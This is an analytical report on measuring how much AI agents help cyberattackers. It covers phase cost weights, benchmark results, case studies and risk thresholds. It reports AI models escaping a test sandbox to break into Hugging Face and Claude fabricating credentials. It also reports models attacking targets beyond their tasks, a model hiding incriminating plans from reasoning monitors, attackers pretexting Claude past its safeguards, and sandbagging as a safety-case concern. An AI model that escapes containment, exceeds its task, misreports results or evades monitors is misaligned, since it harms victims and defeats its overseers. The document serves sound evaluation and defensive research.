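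An agent's success rate on a phase isn't enough to work out how much money it saves an attacker. Suppose a phase costs $10,000 when a person does it, and an agent attempts it for $100 with a 10% chance of success. The attacker needs ten attempts on average. If a person can check each attempt for $200, the phase now costs $3,000, a saving of 70%. If each check takes a day of expert work and costs $1,500, the phase costs $16,000 at the same success rate, and the attacker is better off without the agent. An evaluator therefore has to record the price of each attempt and the human work it requires, which few of the published tests do.

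### How the Gemini models scored

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the first model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved both of the simplest ones, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. Its success rates by skill were:

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Operational security, such as evading discovery | 40% |
| Malware development | 30% |
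| Information gathering | 11.11% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% |

The researchers link hiding, the model's best skill, mainly to installation and to command and control, which together average less than 10% of the cost in their survey. The model did much worse at developing exploits, which belongs largely to weaponization, the most expensive phase. Weighting by cost would therefore make the 40% look less impressive. But hiding matters beyond its share of the cost, because an intruder who gets caught may lose everything spent so far.

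Later models did far better on the hard challenges. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the Gemini 2.5 models solved six of 12 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, though it found an unintended shortcut on two of them. These results aren't directly comparable with Gemini 2.0 Flash's one of 12. That model was limited to 30 commands per challenge, while in the later tests Google ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With 200 attempts, even a model that succeeds 1% of the time has an 87% chance of being counted as solving the challenge.

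Because the old challenges had nearly all been solved, Google introduced 13 harder ones, each a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them. Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the "critical capability level", at which Google would expect severe additional harm.

Google uses cost estimates to interpret these scores. Its experts estimated the cost of each phase of past attacks, and its researchers then estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. But the headline results are counts of solved challenges, so outsiders can't check how Google gets from 11 of 12 challenges solved to an estimate of how much attackers would save.

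The price of running the model has also started to matter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the critical level. In Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power, it did considerably worse once the testers accounted for the extra cost, and spending a lot on the mode didn't make the model more capable. Google has since developed Gemini 4 Argon (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026), so these results also describe an older model.

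### Other evidence about attackers' costs

The survey divided attacks into phases and asked for cost ranges, an approach it borrowed from *Breaking the Cyber Kill Chain by Modelling Resource Costs* (Haga, Meland and Sindre, 2020). In their model, each phase requires a set of resources, such as skills, equipment, software or a bribed insider. The model is structured as an attack tree, with resources in place of actions, and gives a range of costs from the cheapest way to get every resource to the most expensive.

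Their example is an attack on a ship's electronic chart system. To study the system, the attacker could use cheap simulation software or buy a real unit for $10,000 to $30,000. Delivery is expensive because the system isn't connected to any outside network, so somebody has to get onto the bridge or bribe a person who can. Delivery is therefore the phase that limits the attacker, and an AI agent on a computer could do little to make it cheaper.

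Haga and colleagues estimated the prices themselves. They give each price a confidence value between 0 and 1, average the values across the alternatives for each resource, and multiply those averages together. Ten resources at 0.8 each give an overall confidence of 0.11, so the value falls as the analyst adds detail, even if the detail improves the estimate. They recommend the model for specific attacks with few alternatives. The model leaves out what the attacker hopes to gain, so it can show that an attack is affordable but not that anyone would want to carry it out.

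Records of real criminals would be better evidence than estimates, though each kind leaves something out:

- **Leaked records from ransomware gangs** may show what a gang paid its members. But one member may work on several phases, and a salary doesn't show how many hours went into each.
- **Prices for initial access** show what criminals charge for a foothold in a company's network. They cover only the break-in, and the seller chose a company that was easy to enter, not one that the buyer wanted.
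- **Timelines in incident reports** show how many days passed between phases. Elapsed time is not labour, however. The outsider at the furniture company copied the records slowly to avoid notice, which may have taken a week but only an hour of work.

Access prices still put a useful upper limit on how much money AI can save an attacker on the break-in. If a foothold in a company like the furniture maker sells for $1,000, an attacker willing to buy one can't save more than $1,000 by using AI to break in, however many weeks of expert work the break-in would otherwise take. This limit doesn't apply to a spy who needs to get into one particular company and can't find anyone selling access to it.

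Evaluators without data for their own scenario may borrow weights from another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a risk model, applies the bottlenecks of ransomware attacks to the takeover of a Windows network, while acknowledging that the decisive phases differ. The choice of weights can matter a lot, since changing only the values for lateral movement and exfiltration, within the ranges it considers, moves the combined result for one group of attackers from about 0.05 to about 0.12. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists bottleneck analysis and a structured dataset of past operations as work to be done.

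### Costs that come from human attackers

All these weights are based on human costs, so the evaluator should replace them with the agent's own costs for any phase that an agent takes over. The two can differ greatly. Reading ten thousand documents is tedious and expensive for a person but inexpensive for an AI model, while a task that an experienced intruder does without thinking may take an agent hundreds of attempts. Human costs remain the right weights for the other phases, because an attacker still pays people to do whatever the agent can't. The evaluator should recalculate the shares after each advance in what agents can do, as the example with 41.5 units shows.

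The survey assumes that the attacker has no AI tools, which is a bigger problem now than it was in 2025. Suppose models that anyone can download have already reduced the cost of preparing a way into the furniture company from 30 units to 6, and a new model reduces it to 3. The new model's user saves 27 units out of 100, or 27%, compared with an attacker who has no AI, but only 3 units out of 76, or 4%, compared with one who uses the older models. A company deciding whether to release the new model needs the 4% figure, because the 27% includes what the older models already save attackers.

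The share of effort that goes into preparation also depends on the number of victims. Someone who writes an exploit for the dealer server's flaw can use it on every company that runs the same software. With ten victims, preparation takes 3 units per company instead of 30, even without AI. If AI then cuts preparation to a tenth of that, the attacker saves only another 2.7 of the 73 units per company. The survey's large share for weaponization therefore fits a spy who needs a new exploit for one target better than a criminal who reuses an old one.

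### Attackers who change their plans

A fixed basket of attacks will underestimate how much AI saves attackers if they switch to the attacks it makes cheaper. A fixed basket of groceries has the same weakness, because shoppers buy chicken when beef becomes expensive, and the old basket then exaggerates the rise in their cost of living.

Suppose it costs an attacker 100 units to reach the furniture company's records through the dealer server and 120 units to reach them by tricking an employee. A sensible attacker uses the server. AI then reduces the cost of tricking an employee to 40 units and leaves the cost of the server route unchanged. An evaluator who follows only the server route sees no saving, and one who averages the two routes sees a fall of 36%. The attacker, however, switches to tricking an employee and saves 60%.

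Cheaper attacks can also change whom attackers target. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that most phases have needed skilled people, and that replacing those people with AI could produce far more attacks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that attackers don't need a reliable agent if attempts are cheap, because a few successes can pay for many failures. It predicts that attackers will go after unusual or custom-built systems that were once too much trouble. *Ransomware 3.0* makes a similar prediction about small victims and reports that one complete run of its prototype costs about $0.70.

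That figure covers only the AI model's tokens. A criminal also has to get into the network, negotiate with the victim and collect the money without getting caught, and these steps may account for most of the cost once the rest is nearly free. All three works explain why attackers would expand better than they explain how far attackers would get before reaching the next bottleneck. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises the more extreme possibility that, with fully autonomous attacks, the number of attacks would depend on what AI can do rather than on how many attackers there are. Cost shares from past attacks would then be of little use for predicting the number of future ones.

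Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and intend to keep updating their basket. Between updates, evaluators can reduce the error by working out the cost of several routes to the same goal, including ones that are too expensive for attackers to use often. They can then find the cheapest route before AI, as Schneier did with the safe, and compare it with the cheapest route after AI.

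## Recording which phases humans and AI carry out

The cost of each phase depends on whether people or AI do the work. Tests on cyber ranges show what an agent can do, but attackers may keep some jobs for themselves. Reports on real campaigns are the main evidence of how attackers divide the work between people and AI. These reports often describe a whole campaign with one phrase, such as "end to end" or "90% autonomous", which hides how that division differs between phases.

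### Five questions for each phase

For each phase, an investigator can record who chose the goal, who planned the work, who carried it out, who checked the results and who approved the move to the next phase. At the furniture company, the outsider might tell an agent to find a way from the dealer server to the finance system. The agent plans the search, finds the maintenance password and confirms that it works, and the outsider then decides whether to use it. If the investigator labelled this phase "AI", readers would not know that the outsider could have stopped the intrusion there.

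Ordinary software needs its own entry, because a fixed script may start the next phase without a person or a model deciding anything. It also helps to record how often people refused or changed the AI's proposals. Someone who approves all 20 requests may have little influence on the campaign, while someone who rejects five of them probably has a lot. "Unknown" should be separate from "nobody", since a log with no human approvals may just be incomplete.

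### Anthropic's espionage and extortion cases

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and got Claude to take part by pretending to work for legitimate security firms and giving it small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped the networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. The group's own software tracked progress and moved the operation from one phase to the next.

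Human operators made three kinds of decision: whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take and keep. Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Claims "90% Autonomous" AI Hacking Campaign* quotes Anthropic's figure of "4-6 critical decision points". But Anthropic doesn't report how often the operators rejected a proposal, so it is hard to know how much they steered the campaign.

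It is also unclear who checked the results. Claude tested logins itself, but it often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data, including credentials that didn't work. According to Anthropic, the attackers therefore had to validate all of Claude's reported findings. That could take a person a long time, but in the company's two worked examples, operators spent only minutes on review.

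Descriptions of an AI's autonomy can seem to conflict, as they did in an earlier case. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from organisations in several countries and extort money from them. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, and Expert Insights' *Anthropic* lists Claude's tasks, from reconnaissance to the ransom note. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop. In November, however, Anthropic contrasted the case with the espionage campaign, saying that humans in the extortion case had remained "very much in the loop directing operations". Both descriptions can be true if Claude carried out the phases and a person told it what to do.

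### Cases from 2026

In most of the cyber operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), AI carried out or coordinated attacks. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. AI's autonomy varied even within one campaign. In a Russian espionage operation, a person made each targeting decision, but scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied victims' files without human involvement. AI agents also checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected.

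Operations in which AI acted more autonomously were not always more harmful. In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic describes, a human directed every step of the operation.

In January 2026 an intruder inside a Mexican water utility asked Claude to gather information about the office network. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how Claude found a server connected to the industrial equipment, recognised its importance and tried a long list of passwords on it, none of which worked. The intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems. Claude therefore chose this target itself, within an operation that a person was directing.

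In July, AI models chose the victim as well. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, gained more control of the machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agent did, but could not determine which model it used or why it attacked the company.

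OpenAI (2026) answered both questions five days later. The agent ran on OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company was testing on ExploitGym with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's staff had set the task, but the models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke in to get them. Neither company describes a person approving any of these steps. The models had moved through several OpenAI machines before they reached the internet, so the intrusion began earlier than Hugging Face's phrase "end to end" implies.

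The table shows who carried out each phase in five of these cases. A dash means that the accounts above leave this unclear.

| Phase | Extortion, 2025 | Chinese espionage, 2025 | Russian espionage, 2026 | Water utility, 2026 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | – | People | People | AI chose the industrial server; otherwise – | AI |
| Reconnaissance | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
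| Getting in | AI, with people directing | AI, after human approval | AI, with people directing | – | AI |
| Finding credentials and moving through the network | AI, with people directing | AI, after human approval | AI, with people directing | AI | AI |
| Collecting and copying data | AI | AI, with people approving what to take | AI, partly on a schedule | AI | AI |
| Using the results | AI wrote the ransom note | People probably passed access to other teams | – | – | – |

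AI did most of the technical work in all five cases, so the cases differ mainly in who chose the target and who gave approval. These are the entries investigators most often have to leave blank. A victim's logs record only what the intruder did, so investigators may need the AI company's logs to see the instructions behind it. At Hugging Face, they needed both sets of logs.

### What "80% to 90%" could mean

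Suppose a campaign against the furniture company consists of 100 actions. AI carries out 95 of them, mostly scans, searches and logins, over four hours. People carry out the other five and work for six hours, mainly comparing possible victims and checking the AI's findings. They also make the three choices that determine the outcome: to attack this company, to use the maintenance account while the IT staff are asleep, and to take the payroll records.

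| Measure | AI | People | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| Hours worked | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Choices that determined the outcome | 0 | 3 | 0% |

All three percentages are correct, but the first, the share of actions, is easy to inflate. If the AI tries another 900 passwords without success, its share rises to 99.5%, although nobody's role has changed. Real logs contain many such failures. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face found most of the agent's roughly 17,600 actions "went nowhere". The company's investigators also grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, according to the timeline excerpt skybrian published in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. A percentage based on clusters could differ from one based on single actions.

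Counting decisions avoids this problem, but someone has to judge which decisions mattered. One test is whether a different choice would have changed the outcome. Claude's decision to try the water utility's industrial server made little difference because the passwords failed. If one had worked, that decision might have been the most important in the intrusion.

Anthropic's estimate of AI's share of the espionage campaign uses two different bases. The company credits AI with 80% to 90% of "tactical operations" and humans with 10% to 20% of "total effort". These figures are consistent only if the strategic work, such as choosing targets, took almost no effort. If strategic work took a quarter of the total effort and people did all of it, an AI that did 85% of the tactical work would have done only about 64% of all the work. Anthropic based its estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of requests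 to Claude, and it couldn't see work that people did elsewhere.

The company's two worked examples allow a rough comparison by time. Developing and using an exploit took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to 20 minutes. In both cases, Claude's share of the combined time is between 86% and 99%. But these are only two parts of the campaign, and the times don't include the work people did to build the software that ran the campaign.

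The human minutes per intrusion are more useful than any percentage for estimating how many victims an attacker can handle. The two examples add up to between seven and 30 minutes of an operator's time. Someone working an eight-hour day could supervise these steps for 16 to 68 victims, if checking for results that Claude invented didn't add much time. Human approval at every phase may do little to limit the size of a campaign if each approval takes only a few minutes.

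### Disputes over the evidence

Many security specialists were unimpressed by the November report, which a consultant quoted by The Stack summed up as "90% Flex 10% Value". It contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses that other organisations can look for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, criticised this omission and called the techniques "all off-the-shelf things". The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without indicators, defenders couldn't tell whether the campaign had hit them too.

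Anthropic had already acknowledged in its report that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, but argued that the way AI combined them made the campaign new. That is a reasonable answer to Beaumont's second point, since cheaper labour can make familiar techniques more dangerous. The lack of evidence was a more serious fault. Anthropic had informed the authorities and some of the affected organisations, but outsiders could not check its account. SC Media noted at the time that confirmation from victims and governments often takes a while. Anthropic's 2026 report does include indicators for several groups.

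To check the 80% to 90% estimate, a reviewer would need the logs and Anthropic's rules for counting. Indicators such as internet addresses would not have settled the argument, because they can help confirm that an attack took place but not whether a person or a model decided to send a particular command.

Other sceptics asked why criminals were getting much better results from AI than everyone else. This objection is weaker now that models have completed entire cyber ranges without help, but those 2026 results don't confirm an estimate about an older model.

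The evidence on the Hugging Face intrusion is stronger because Hugging Face and OpenAI, which developed the AI models, each investigated it. OpenAI also asked outside specialists, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done. Hugging Face later worked on its post-mortem with OpenAI, so the two companies' accounts are not fully independent.

### What case reports add to tests

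Case reports show how AI performs against real networks. In the Hugging Face intrusion, models completed every phase while the company's detection system was running. The models moved between machines with stolen and forged credentials rather than further exploits, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, so a test of exploit development would have missed an ability they needed. The Russian group constantly rebuilt its malware, which suggests another test, in which the defences start detecting the agent's tools halfway through a run.

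These records also show which phases attackers want help with. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues examined, 69% used AI to develop malware or other capabilities, but only 6.5% used it for lateral movement. Most cyber ranges focus on activity inside the network, where few of these attackers used Claude. Many attackers may never have reached the lateral movement phase, or may have used other tools once inside, so the low figure doesn't show that Claude was bad at it.

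A case report can't provide a success rate for AI. One activist, working alone with Claude, got into at least 14 of 42 targets that Anthropic tracked, but the activist's own skill contributed to that result, and Anthropic chose the case as one of its "most notable and novel". Dragos warns against exaggerating the threat to industrial systems, where it had not seen attackers use AI to cause disruption autonomously.

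The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only campaigns that someone detected and disclosed. Suppose attackers run 100 campaigns, of which 20 rely heavily on AI and 80 use it only occasionally. If an AI company detects half of the first group and 5% of the second, it will find ten campaigns with heavy AI use and four with light use. Campaigns with heavy use would then make up 71% of the known cases but only 20% of all campaigns. The bias could also run the other way, because AI companies can't observe attackers who run downloaded models on private machines.

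A record of what people did also doesn't show whether they had to do it. The operators in the espionage campaign may have approved each exploit because Claude made too many mistakes, or because they were afraid of being caught. An evaluator could investigate this by running the same model on a cyber range with and without a person who approves each phase. If the model does equally well without the person, attackers could probably drop the approvals whenever they were willing to take the risk.

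## Combining the results into a judgement of risk

Evaluators produce many separate results, which a developer or government then has to use to decide, for example, whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The method used to combine the results can affect the decision as much as the tests do.

### Mean, minimum and product

Suppose an agent attacks networks like the furniture company's. Its success rates are 0.95 for studying the company, 0.90 for breaking in, 0.85 for finding a password, 0.50 for moving through the network and 0.90 for copying out the records. Three simple rules give very different totals:

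| Rule | Result | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.82 | Strength in one phase makes up for weakness in another | The attack needs every phase |
| Minimum | 0.50 | The weakest phase alone decides the outcome | The agent also fails elsewhere, or the attacker has a way around the weakest phase |
| Product | 0.33 | The attack needs every phase, and each rate still holds after the earlier phases | The rates come from isolated tasks, or the attacker has other routes |

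The mean is useful for judging the risk from an attacker who needs help with only one phase, if that phase is equally likely to be any of the five. It is a poor guide to whole intrusions, because an agent that scores 1 on four phases and 0 on the other has a mean of 0.80, almost the same as this agent's, but could never complete an intrusion alone.

If the attack needs every phase, the agent can't finish more often than it completes the weakest one, so the lowest rate is an upper limit. The agent would reach that limit if its other failures all fell on networks where it also failed to move between machines. If each failure fell on a different network, the failures would add up to 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.90, and the agent would finish only 10% of the time. The five rates therefore show only that the overall success rate is between 0.10 and 0.50. Multiplying them gives a single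 value in that range by assuming that the failures are independent.

None of the three totals depends on which phase is the weak one. They would be the same if the agent scored 0.50 at breaking in and 0.90 at moving through the network. But criminals can buy a foothold from other criminals, so that agent would be more useful to anyone willing to buy access.

An untested phase causes a worse problem. If the evaluator had never tested movement through the network, the missing test would make the agent look better under every rule. The mean of the other four scores would be 0.90, the minimum 0.85 and the product 0.65. The evaluator could conclude only that the agent would finish at most 65% of whole intrusions, assuming the four tested phases are independent.

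A profile, which lists each phase's score and marks the untested phases, avoids these problems. It doesn't give the yes or no that a decision requires, and people do quote the score they like best. But a single number involves a similar choice, made when somebody picks the rule for combining the scores, and readers are less likely to notice that choice. It is better to publish the profile and to settle before the tests which results would lead to which decision.

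### Arguing from failure to inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Formal safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, adapted the method to cyberattacks. Their template sets out an inability argument, which claims that a model could not cause serious harm even with no safeguards. It goes roughly like this:

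1. The developer claims that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developer picks risk models, each of which combines a type of attacker, a method and a target. In one example, AI lets a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
3. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which stand in for the real activity. These might be CTF challenges, with a pass mark based on how well people at each level of skill do.
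4. The developer tests the model and shows that it stays below the pass mark.
5. The developer shows that the testers got the best out of the model, and that it did not deliberately underperform.

The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models. The reasoning is that an AI system that can't help with simple attacks probably can't help with harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but tasks that are easy for people aren't always easy for AI systems. Agents almost always failed one 3CB task that its designers had thought very easy.

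Goemans and colleagues list other ways the argument could fail, which they call defeaters. A developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on. Separate scores may miss what several abilities can achieve together. A government's hackers may train the model on a private collection of security flaws and so get more out of it than the testers did. The template's safeguards include outside review and cautious pass marks. For new kinds of attack that nobody can list in advance, it relies on monitoring after release and on taking the model offline if necessary, although a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

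The template also treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities instead. If an argument needs five independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. The argument therefore has a 41% chance of failing, but this is not the chance that the model is dangerous.

An inability argument depends on models failing the proxy tasks, and they soon stopped failing. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models' scores on a CTF test rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* announced that the company would plan as though each new model could reach "High", the second-highest level in its rules. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. By September it had retired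 the two tests it had used to assess that level, because they were saturated.

A high score on a proxy task removes the evidence that a model can't carry out a real attack, but doesn't prove that it can. The developer then needs harder tests or a different argument. Google introduced 13 harder challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro's failure on all of them supported a new inability argument for that model. OpenAI's main argument is now that safeguards prevent harm even though the model is capable of causing it. That argument needs its own evidence, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes full safety cases as something the company is still working towards.

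### Estimating the damage in dollars

Instead of asking whether a model crosses a line, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate how much damage attackers would do with it each year. Murray and several of the co-authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. The team built nine risk models, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states, and each uses the same basic formula:

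expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

One of the nine covers ransomware attacks on small businesses by groups in the middle of a five-level scale of ability. The attackers exploit a program reachable from the internet, then extort the victim by stealing and locking its data. The furniture company could easily be a victim.

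To build the model, Murray and colleagues first selected the ATT&CK tactics whose failure would stop the attack. In some of the nine models, they also set the chance of success at preparation to 100%, because attackers who fail to prepare never start an attack. They accounted for those failures by lowering the number of attempts.

They then estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using incident statistics, case studies and an expert's review. To add the effect of AI, they linked each factor to one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench consists of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, used five from each benchmark, and took the hardest task a model can solve as the measure of its ability.

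Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited estimated the value each factor would take if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task. For each combination of factor and task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert could have to make 50 sets of estimates. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated again.

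Finally, a program combined the experts' answers. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. One of the factors, the chance of success, is itself the product of the probabilities of the steps, each assuming the previous step succeeded. The result is a range of possible damage, with a probability for each part of the range.

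These invented numbers show how modest changes add up:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 | × 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | × 1.1 |
| **Expected yearly damage** | **$20 million** | **$59.4 million** | **× 3** |

No factor rises by more than half, but the damage almost triples. Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of 16.

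The experts' real answers were very uncertain. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark task became harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value. The average simulated damage was above the middle half of the results, which means that a few very high estimates raised it substantially.

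Only the small-business ransomware model has estimates from human experts. Murray and colleagues produced estimates for the whole set by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different specialists. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Claude's and the experts' predictions of the increase in total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten. The finding that the AI of 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios therefore depends heavily on one language model's estimates.

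The benchmarks have also aged. The best Cybench score that Murray and colleagues used was 55%, and Claude Mythos Preview has since solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic gave it. Any factor linked to Cybench is now at or near its maximum, so it can't reflect further progress. Neither benchmark tests social engineering.

Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their method is more useful for finding exactly where people disagree. Two people who argue about whether a model is "dangerous" may find that they agree about its chance of breaking in and disagree only about how many new criminals it would attract, a question researchers can investigate separately.

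### Developers' thresholds

In practice, AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are descriptions of what a model would have to be able to do before stronger safeguards become necessary. The Frontier Model Forum's comparison of its members' rules includes these:

| Company and level | The model can |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove a bottleneck to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
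| OpenAI, Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| Anthropic | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, such as ones that use new chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware or large intrusions that are hard to detect |
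| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |

One model could easily be above one company's risk threshold and below another's. OpenAI's Critical level requires the model to succeed, largely by itself, against hardened systems, which their owners have deliberately made difficult to attack. Anthropic's threshold also covers a model that only helps skilled people, and doesn't specify how well protected the target is. Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm, so applying it takes both test scores and some estimate of how many attackers would use the model and what damage they would do, which SaferAI's method is meant to supply.

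The wording leaves a lot to judgement. The Forum says its members have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help or as best practice in security. Meta is more specific than most. One of its thresholds is the automated takeover of a company network with good protection, such as full patching and multi-factor login. The furniture company's neglected server would not count as hardened under any of these rules, so an agent could rob that company every time and still be below OpenAI's Critical level.

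### How OpenAI reached "Critical"

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that after a few days of tests the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that was not yet being done under stricter security requirements. On 1 September it concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model with additional safeguards.

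The first of the two Critical conditions is about unknown flaws in hardened systems. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was only indirect evidence that it met this condition, because the flaws in that benchmark were already known. The two zero-days it used during the test on recent flaws were more relevant.

The most direct evidence came from long trials on a browser and an operating system. OpenAI's specialists supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not give the model ideas or steer its research. The model had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. It built the browser exploit that escaped the sandbox, and in the operating system trial it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

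However, two systems are not "many". OpenAI has also withheld their names and settings because the systems may still be vulnerable, so outsiders can't judge how hardened they were. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of products. The model found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's and Irregular's results may differ because OpenAI gave the model more time or more helpers, or because the testers meant different things by "hardened".

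OpenAI therefore had to judge how far a few successes would extend to other systems. It published a score that would indicate a dangerous level of ability for several of its biology tests, but for cybersecurity it says only that it believes, based on its evaluations, that the model meets the threshold. Caution was reasonable, because waiting for successes against many systems would have meant developing a Critical model without the safeguards that OpenAI's own rules require. A mistaken Critical rating would mainly have hurt legitimate users, since OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some defensive work.

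The evidence OpenAI presented on 1 September covered only finding and exploiting flaws. It did not include a complete network intrusion, and AISI's results on Zero Energy came three months later. A model reaches the threshold by meeting either of two conditions, so its rating depends on its best result, and a weak phase doesn't lower it. GPT-6 Astra's score of 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks did not affect its rating.

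This rule makes sense if a working exploit for a widely used system is dangerous by itself, since other people could carry out the remaining phases. But "Critical" doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra can break into any well-defended company, stay hidden and steal its records.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August. Evaluators who quote a rating should therefore give its date and the version of the framework used to assign it.

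### Why capability is not the same as risk

How useful a model is to an attacker can depend heavily on the kind of access they have. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra with its ordinary safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders, it completed 92%, although its ability to write exploits was the same.

Attackers will try to get around the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of prompts designed to do this, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A high refusal rate isn't enough without other safeguards, because attackers can try repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This doesn't estimate how often real attackers succeed, because their attempts are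 not independent and OpenAI also blocks responses and suspends accounts.

A less capable model can pose the greater risk. Suppose model A succeeds in 60% of attacks but its safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to misuse it, while model B succeeds in 30% and anyone can download it. If criminals make 1,000 attempts with each, model A gives them six successful attacks and model B gives them 300.

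Risk also depends on who wants to attack and how well the victims defend themselves. An agent that is excellent at sabotaging factories adds little risk if hardly anyone wants to sabotage them. The furniture company can reduce its risk by updating the dealer server, even though the update doesn't change any model's test scores.

Finally, a model may attack someone even when its user has no malicious intent. OpenAI treats this as a separate danger that needs its own safeguards. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into systems outside its task in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But GPT-6 Astra did attack outside targets in some of AISI's simulations, so the result depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's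 monitors read. A safeguard such as this monitoring can therefore weaken from one model to the next, even if nobody changes it.

### A reporting template

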